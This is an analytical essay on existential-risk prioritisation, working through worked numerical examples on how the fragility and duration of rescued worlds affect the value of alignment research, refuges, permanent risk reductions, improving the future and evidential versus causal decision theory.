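Suppose, as before, that we are 60% confident that our world is permanently vulnerable, 10% that it is temporarily vulnerable and 30% that it is invulnerable. The risk this century is 20% in both vulnerable types, and an action cuts that risk by a tenth. If we learn that the action prevented a catastrophe, we can practically rule out the invulnerable world. Permanent vulnerability remains six times as likely as temporary vulnerability, because the action was equally likely to prevent a catastrophe in either case.

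A rescue changes that ratio only if the two types of world differ in how dangerous they are now. If the risk this century were 5% in the temporarily vulnerable world, the ratio would rise from six to twenty-four. But a temporary danger might be unusually severe while it lasts. If it posed a 40% risk this century, the ratio would fall from six to three, and the rescue would be mildly encouraging evidence that the danger is temporary.

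A second rescue would be much more informative. Suppose the temporary danger was due to end with this century, leaving a risk of 0.01% in the next, but the same kind of action prevents another catastrophe next century. If both worlds face the same risk this century, that second rescue is 2,000 times as likely in the permanently vulnerable world, so the ratio would rise from 6 to 12,000.

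## Which work still looks valuable if rescued worlds are fragile?

Funders can't wait for evidence from rescues, so they must judge in advance which worlds each project would save and how long those worlds would last. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* compared this to mission hedging, in which a charity buys investments that pay best when its money would do the most good. Trammell accepted the comparison, since efforts to reduce existential risk should ideally succeed in the worlds where survival is most valuable.

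### Which worlds does each project save?

Defences against asteroids and volcanoes save worlds that are no more fragile than average, but natural catastrophes are rare. Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. Suppose we are 70% confident that our world is permanently vulnerable, with a risk of 20% a century, and 30% confident that it is invulnerable and faces only the natural risk. Removing all of this century's natural risk is then worth 0.30*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing a tenth of this century's man-made risk is worth only 0.07*v*, even though it would prevent about 140 times as many catastrophes.

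This ranking depends on the danger being permanent. If we move 10 percentage points of credence from permanently vulnerable worlds to worlds that will be safe from next century onward, the work on man-made risk is worth 20*v* and the work on natural risk only 0.38*v*.

Some man-made dangers have a cause that will outlast the particular threat. The commenter who used the example of bioterrorism concluded that stopping people who want to cause massive harm, whatever technology they use, may be better than defending against current biological techniques. Suppose such people account for 5 percentage points of a 20% risk in every century, but use a different technology each time. Cutting the risk they pose by a tenth is worth 0.025*v* if the defence works only this century and 0.13*v* if it works in every century. A general defence could therefore be the better choice even if it were only a quarter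 as effective.

Work on AI alignment matters most if the problem is neither too hard nor too easy, because the work is unnecessary if alignment is easy and useless if it is hopeless. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John objected that anyone who thinks the range in between is narrow should therefore doubt that extra work can achieve much.

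John's objection lowers the expected number of rescues, but not the value of each one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is moderately hard, and that a programme would raise the chance of success in that case by one percentage point. The programme then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe. If half of the rescued worlds go on to be safe, with a risk of 0.01% a century, the programme is worth about 5*v*. If every new generation of AI brings back the same danger and the risk stays at 20% a century, the programme is worth 0.005*v*.

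Gloor concluded from the same point that alignment research is worth more if others are also raising awareness of the danger and building coalitions of careful research teams. In worlds where alignment is moderately hard, some people would build misaligned AI if safety researchers had no influence on them. Another commenter expected Trammell's argument to shift attention from nuclear war to AI, and away from methods that might produce an "almost aligned" AI, since people could survive such an AI and still have a bad future.

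Refuges are well-stocked shelters whose trained staff would rebuild civilisation after a disaster. They are an expensive way to save lives but might be a cheap way to let future generations exist. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that several factors greatly reduce the potential impact of refuges even if a disaster happens. One is that governments and private owners already have shelters, so a new refuge affects whether civilisation recovers only if the disaster is severe enough that the existing shelters fail but the new one doesn't.

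A comment on *Civilization Recovery Kits*, a forum post about rebuilding after a collapse, applies Trammell's argument to the survivors. If people have just destroyed their own civilisation, we should be less optimistic about what they will achieve in the long run. They would also have to face dangerous technology again. If it brings a 20% risk in each of five centuries before people learn to control it, they have a 33% chance of surviving. A civilisation that avoided the collapse and had only two of those centuries left would have a 64% chance.

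Survivors might instead learn from the disaster. OscarD, a participant in Tremlett's symposium, suggested that a severe pandemic could destroy liberal democracy or frighten people into cooperating to prevent another pandemic. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. Refuges used after an asteroid impact avoid the problem, because the impact isn't evidence of how well the survivors will govern themselves.

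### What if an action lowers later risk too?

Most of these projects lower the risk only once. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also considers actions with longer effects. If every century carries the same risk, removing all of it for *N* centuries is worth only *Nv*, because humanity gets *N* safe centuries and then faces the same risk as before.

An action might instead remove a fraction *f* of the risk in every century, forever. Humanity's expected future if it survives this century rises from *v*/*r* to *v*/[*r*(1 − *f*)]. Before humanity has faced this century's risk, each of these figures is lower by *v*, so the gain is the difference between them:

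*v*/[*r*(1 − *f*)] − *v*/*r* = *fv*/[*r*(1 − *f*)].

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth about 0.56*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for a cut that lasts one century. Even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45*v*. Thorstad concludes that permanent reductions may still fall short of astronomical value if the risk is high.

Under the formula, the last part of the reduction is also worth by far the most. Lowering the risk from 20% to 2% adds 45*v*, but lowering it from 2% to 0.01% adds another 9,950*v*. A 1% chance of reaching 0.01% is therefore worth more than the certainty of reaching 2%.

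The same is true when we aren't sure that our world is dangerous. Suppose we are 60% confident that it is permanently vulnerable, with a risk of 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk in those worlds is worth 0.06*v*. Now consider an effort with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making those worlds safe from next century, with a risk of 0.01%. They have an 80% chance of surviving until then, and safety would add 9,995 centuries to their expected future. The effort is worth

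0.6 × 1/10,000 × 0.8 × 9,995*v* ≈ 0.48*v*,

or eight times as much. A 1 in 80,000 chance would be enough to match the one-century reduction.

This result depends on how soon safety comes, how complete it is and how long it lasts:

| What the effort has a 1 in 10,000 chance of achieving | Value |
|---|---|
| A risk of 0.01% from next century | 0.48*v* |
| A risk of 0.01% after ten dangerous centuries | 0.06*v* |
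| A risk of 1% from next century | 0.005*v* |
| A risk of 0.01% for the next ten centuries, then 20% again | 0.0005*v* |

Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce risk will still exist, or have successors, in millions of years. But they may not have to last that long if they create a kind of safety that later generations have their own reasons to maintain. It is hard to know whether any real project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this, because nobody could measure such a chance.

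The two kinds of work also support each other. If efforts to achieve lasting safety had a one in 100 chance of success, a rescued world could expect about 105 centuries instead of 5. Removing a tenth of this century's risk in the vulnerable worlds would then be worth 1.3*v* instead of 0.06*v*.

### How long do reductions in risk last?

Muñoz Morán, in *Technical Report*, studies lasting effects in more detail with a 2023 model built at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model assigns a risk and a value to each year instead of each century, lowers the risk by some fraction for as long as the action's effect persists, and calculates how much the expected value of the future rises. In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century (about 20% in total) and 0.01% a year for the rest of a 10,000-year future. Halving the risk for five years raises the expected value of the future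 by the equivalent of 28.6 years of the world at its current value.

Muñoz Morán compares four paths of risk and five paths of value. The table shows what it is worth to remove one ten-thousandth of the risk if all years have equal value. The results are in days of the world's present value:

| Path of risk | Effect lasts 1 year | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.04 | 1.7 | 11 | 16 |
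| High, then low for good | 0.6 | 32 | 76 | 114 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.5 | 26 | 62 | 139 |
| Gradually falling | 0.04 | 1.8 | 12 | 18 |

An action's value at first rises almost in proportion to how long its effect lasts, then more slowly. Under constant risk, a very long effect is mostly wasted because humanity probably won't survive to benefit from it. In a time of perils, the increase slows because most of the danger has passed by then. A second dangerous period lowers the value by about a fifth if the effect is short, but raises it if the effect lasts 2,000 years, presumably because the action then helps in both periods.

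The results are nearly the same whether the risk falls gradually or stays constant. A slow decline therefore does not make a rescue much more valuable, as we should expect if most worlds end before the risk gets low.

Growth in value matters far more than any of this. With an effect lasting 50 years in a time of perils, cubic growth raises the value from 32 days to 546,000 years. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken a similar action anyway. (The report's text gives two billion years as the top of the range, but the highest figure in its table is about two million, for an effect lasting 2,000 years.)

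Each of these figures already combines the reduction in risk with the future of the same kind of world, so someone unsure which path is correct can average them without the error of "borrowing". A tiny credence in one scenario can still outweigh the rest, although Rethink Priorities says it won't because all the values are finite. If the effect lasts five years, a one-in-a-million credence in a time of perils with cubic growth contributes about a hundred times as much as certainty of constant risk and constant value.

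### Would improving the future do more good?

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), readers discussed whether extra effort should go towards preventing extinction or towards making the future better if humanity survives. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell compare the two by how much is at stake (scale), how little work others are doing (neglectedness) and how much progress extra work would make (tractability).

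To compare the scale of the two problems, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing 1% of the existential risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.02 points to the expected value of the future. Removing 1% of the shortfall in quality raises the value of a surviving future by 0.9 points, which adds 0.72 points after allowing for the chance of extinction, or 36 times as much. Other plausible inputs give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and the two men settle on roughly 100.

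They guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. Taken literally, their estimates still put quality about 100 times ahead of survival, but they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark." Their caution seems right, because they call tractability their least certain estimate. Improving quality often requires international agreement, whereas a single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment.

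MacAskill and Trammell base their case for neglectedness partly on how much people would pay to stay alive. The US government values a life at about $10 million in its own decisions. At that price, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans by a tenth of a percentage point is worth over $1 trillion. The two therefore expect spending on survival to grow as people recognise the danger. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs could be used this way.

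The link between danger and poor quality strengthens their case. In their example of a well-run and a badly run world, it raises the value of removing 1% of the shortfall in quality from 36 to about 185 times the value of removing 1% of the risk. But this factor of five is smaller than the uncertainty in any of their three estimates, so it should change someone's mind only if the two kinds of work already seemed close in value.

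The length of the future can matter much more. Lasting risk devalues improvements less than rescues, because improvements also count in worlds that were safe all along. Suppose again that we are 70% confident that our world is permanently vulnerable and 30% confident that it is invulnerable. Making every century 1% better is worth 30*v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v*, but the simple product would give 49*v* and wrongly rank it above the improvement.

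If we move 10 percentage points of credence from permanently to temporarily vulnerable worlds, the improvement is worth 38*v* and the rescue 20*v*. The two values are then close enough that the choice depends on cost.

The improvement also has to last. To do more good than the rescue, it must last more than about 24 centuries in the first case and about 7,500 centuries in the second. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this problem in Tremlett's symposium. Extinction is permanent, and survival may be too once a time of perils ends, but the effects of efforts to change values and institutions could easily fade. He asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on some event soon that would permanently fix values or institutions.

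MacAskill replied that such a lock-in is "quite a bit more likely" this century than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely, or whoever settled a star system might be able to defend it against any attacker. Smaller changes could also matter by affecting a later lock-in. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. The disagreement matters because the technology that could make an improvement permanent might also end the time of perils, which would raise the value of rescues.

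John used a calculation to argue for improving the future. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90%, and the best attainable future is 1,000 times as good as the one we would get by default. Preventing extinction multiplies the expected value of the future by 10. John said securing the best future multiplies it by 100, but the correct figure is 1,000, since the 90% risk is the same with or without the improvement. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected that securing the best future would require aligning a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. He also thought extinction might come too soon for other work to have any effect.

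A later post on worlds that survive against the odds gives another reason to hesitate. If survival is unlikely, the worlds that do survive may be strange and very different from one another, so it is hard to find an improvement that helps in most of them. They may also have survived because of some great upheaval that would undo today's policies, so an improvement that lasts in ordinary worlds might not last in these.

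Existential risk also lowers the value of ordinary charity. In the symposium, Christopher Clay suggested that if work on AI safety is bound to fail, the money should go to global health. David Manheim replied that people saved by health programmes in such a world wouldn't live long either, and Clay changed his mind. Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on a long future. John, who thinks improving the future has the higher expected value, spends more of his resources on extinction risk, partly because he would "really prefer not to die" in his 30s.

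Much of the work would be the same whether or not rescued worlds are fragile. When someone asked what people would do differently if they changed their minds, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of examples, because a careful transition to advanced AI would make both survival and a good future more likely. He thought a focus on extinction favours research on controlling AI systems, while a focus on the quality of the future favours work on the rights of digital minds. In a footnote to his essays, MacAskill suggests that efforts to lower risk in later centuries probably look more like work on the quality of the future than work on surviving this century.

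### Is the decision to help evidence about the world?

Gloor found it "a bit fishy" to imagine only the worlds in which one's own contribution makes the difference. Gloor thought Trammell had hinted at this concern by asking whether our choice to reduce existential risk counts as evidence about the future. It does under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

The argument about rescued worlds doesn't depend on either answer. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, and their average over the possible worlds is E[*D·W*]. Worlds where the action has no effect contribute zero to this average, so they drop out without any assumption that the action will succeed.

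Under evidential decision theory, we first update the probabilities of the worlds on the choice, then compare the expected future of someone who acts with that of someone who doesn't. Suppose 90% of our credence is in permanently vulnerable worlds and 10% is in worlds that will be safe from next century, and that the risk this century is 20% in both. Suppose also that people try to remove a tenth of this century's risk in half of the temporarily vulnerable worlds but only a quarter of the permanently vulnerable ones, perhaps because careful civilisations are more likely both to try and to become safe.

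On causal decision theory, the attempt is worth 20*v*. On evidential decision theory, deciding to try raises our credence that the danger is temporary from 10% to 18%, and deciding not to try lowers it to 7%. The expected future is about 1,494*v* if we try and 555*v* if we don't, so trying appears to be worth 939*v*. Most of that value is good news about the kind of world we live in, which the attempt does not affect.

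Trying could also be evidence of a worse world, since people may try harder where they see greater danger, just as more firefighters attend bigger fires. If we swap the two rates, so that people make the attempt in half of the permanently vulnerable worlds and a quarter of the others, the expected future is about 711*v* lower if people try than if they don't. Under evidential decision theory, people then shouldn't try, even though trying lowers the risk in every world. This conclusion may not follow if people already know what usually leads others to try, such as how dangerous their world looks and how careful its people are. Their choice may then give them no further evidence, in which case the two theories agree.

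Preventing extinction would be worth less, even in a world with a long future, if other civilisations would claim most of the resources that humanity left unused by dying out. In the symposium, Maxime Riché suggested that evidential decision theory supports the view that they would. If exact copies of us exist elsewhere in the universe, the theory treats our choice as evidence of what they choose too. This presumably supports the view because a crowded universe contains more of our copies and so matters more to the decision. He and MacAskill agreed that this would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.
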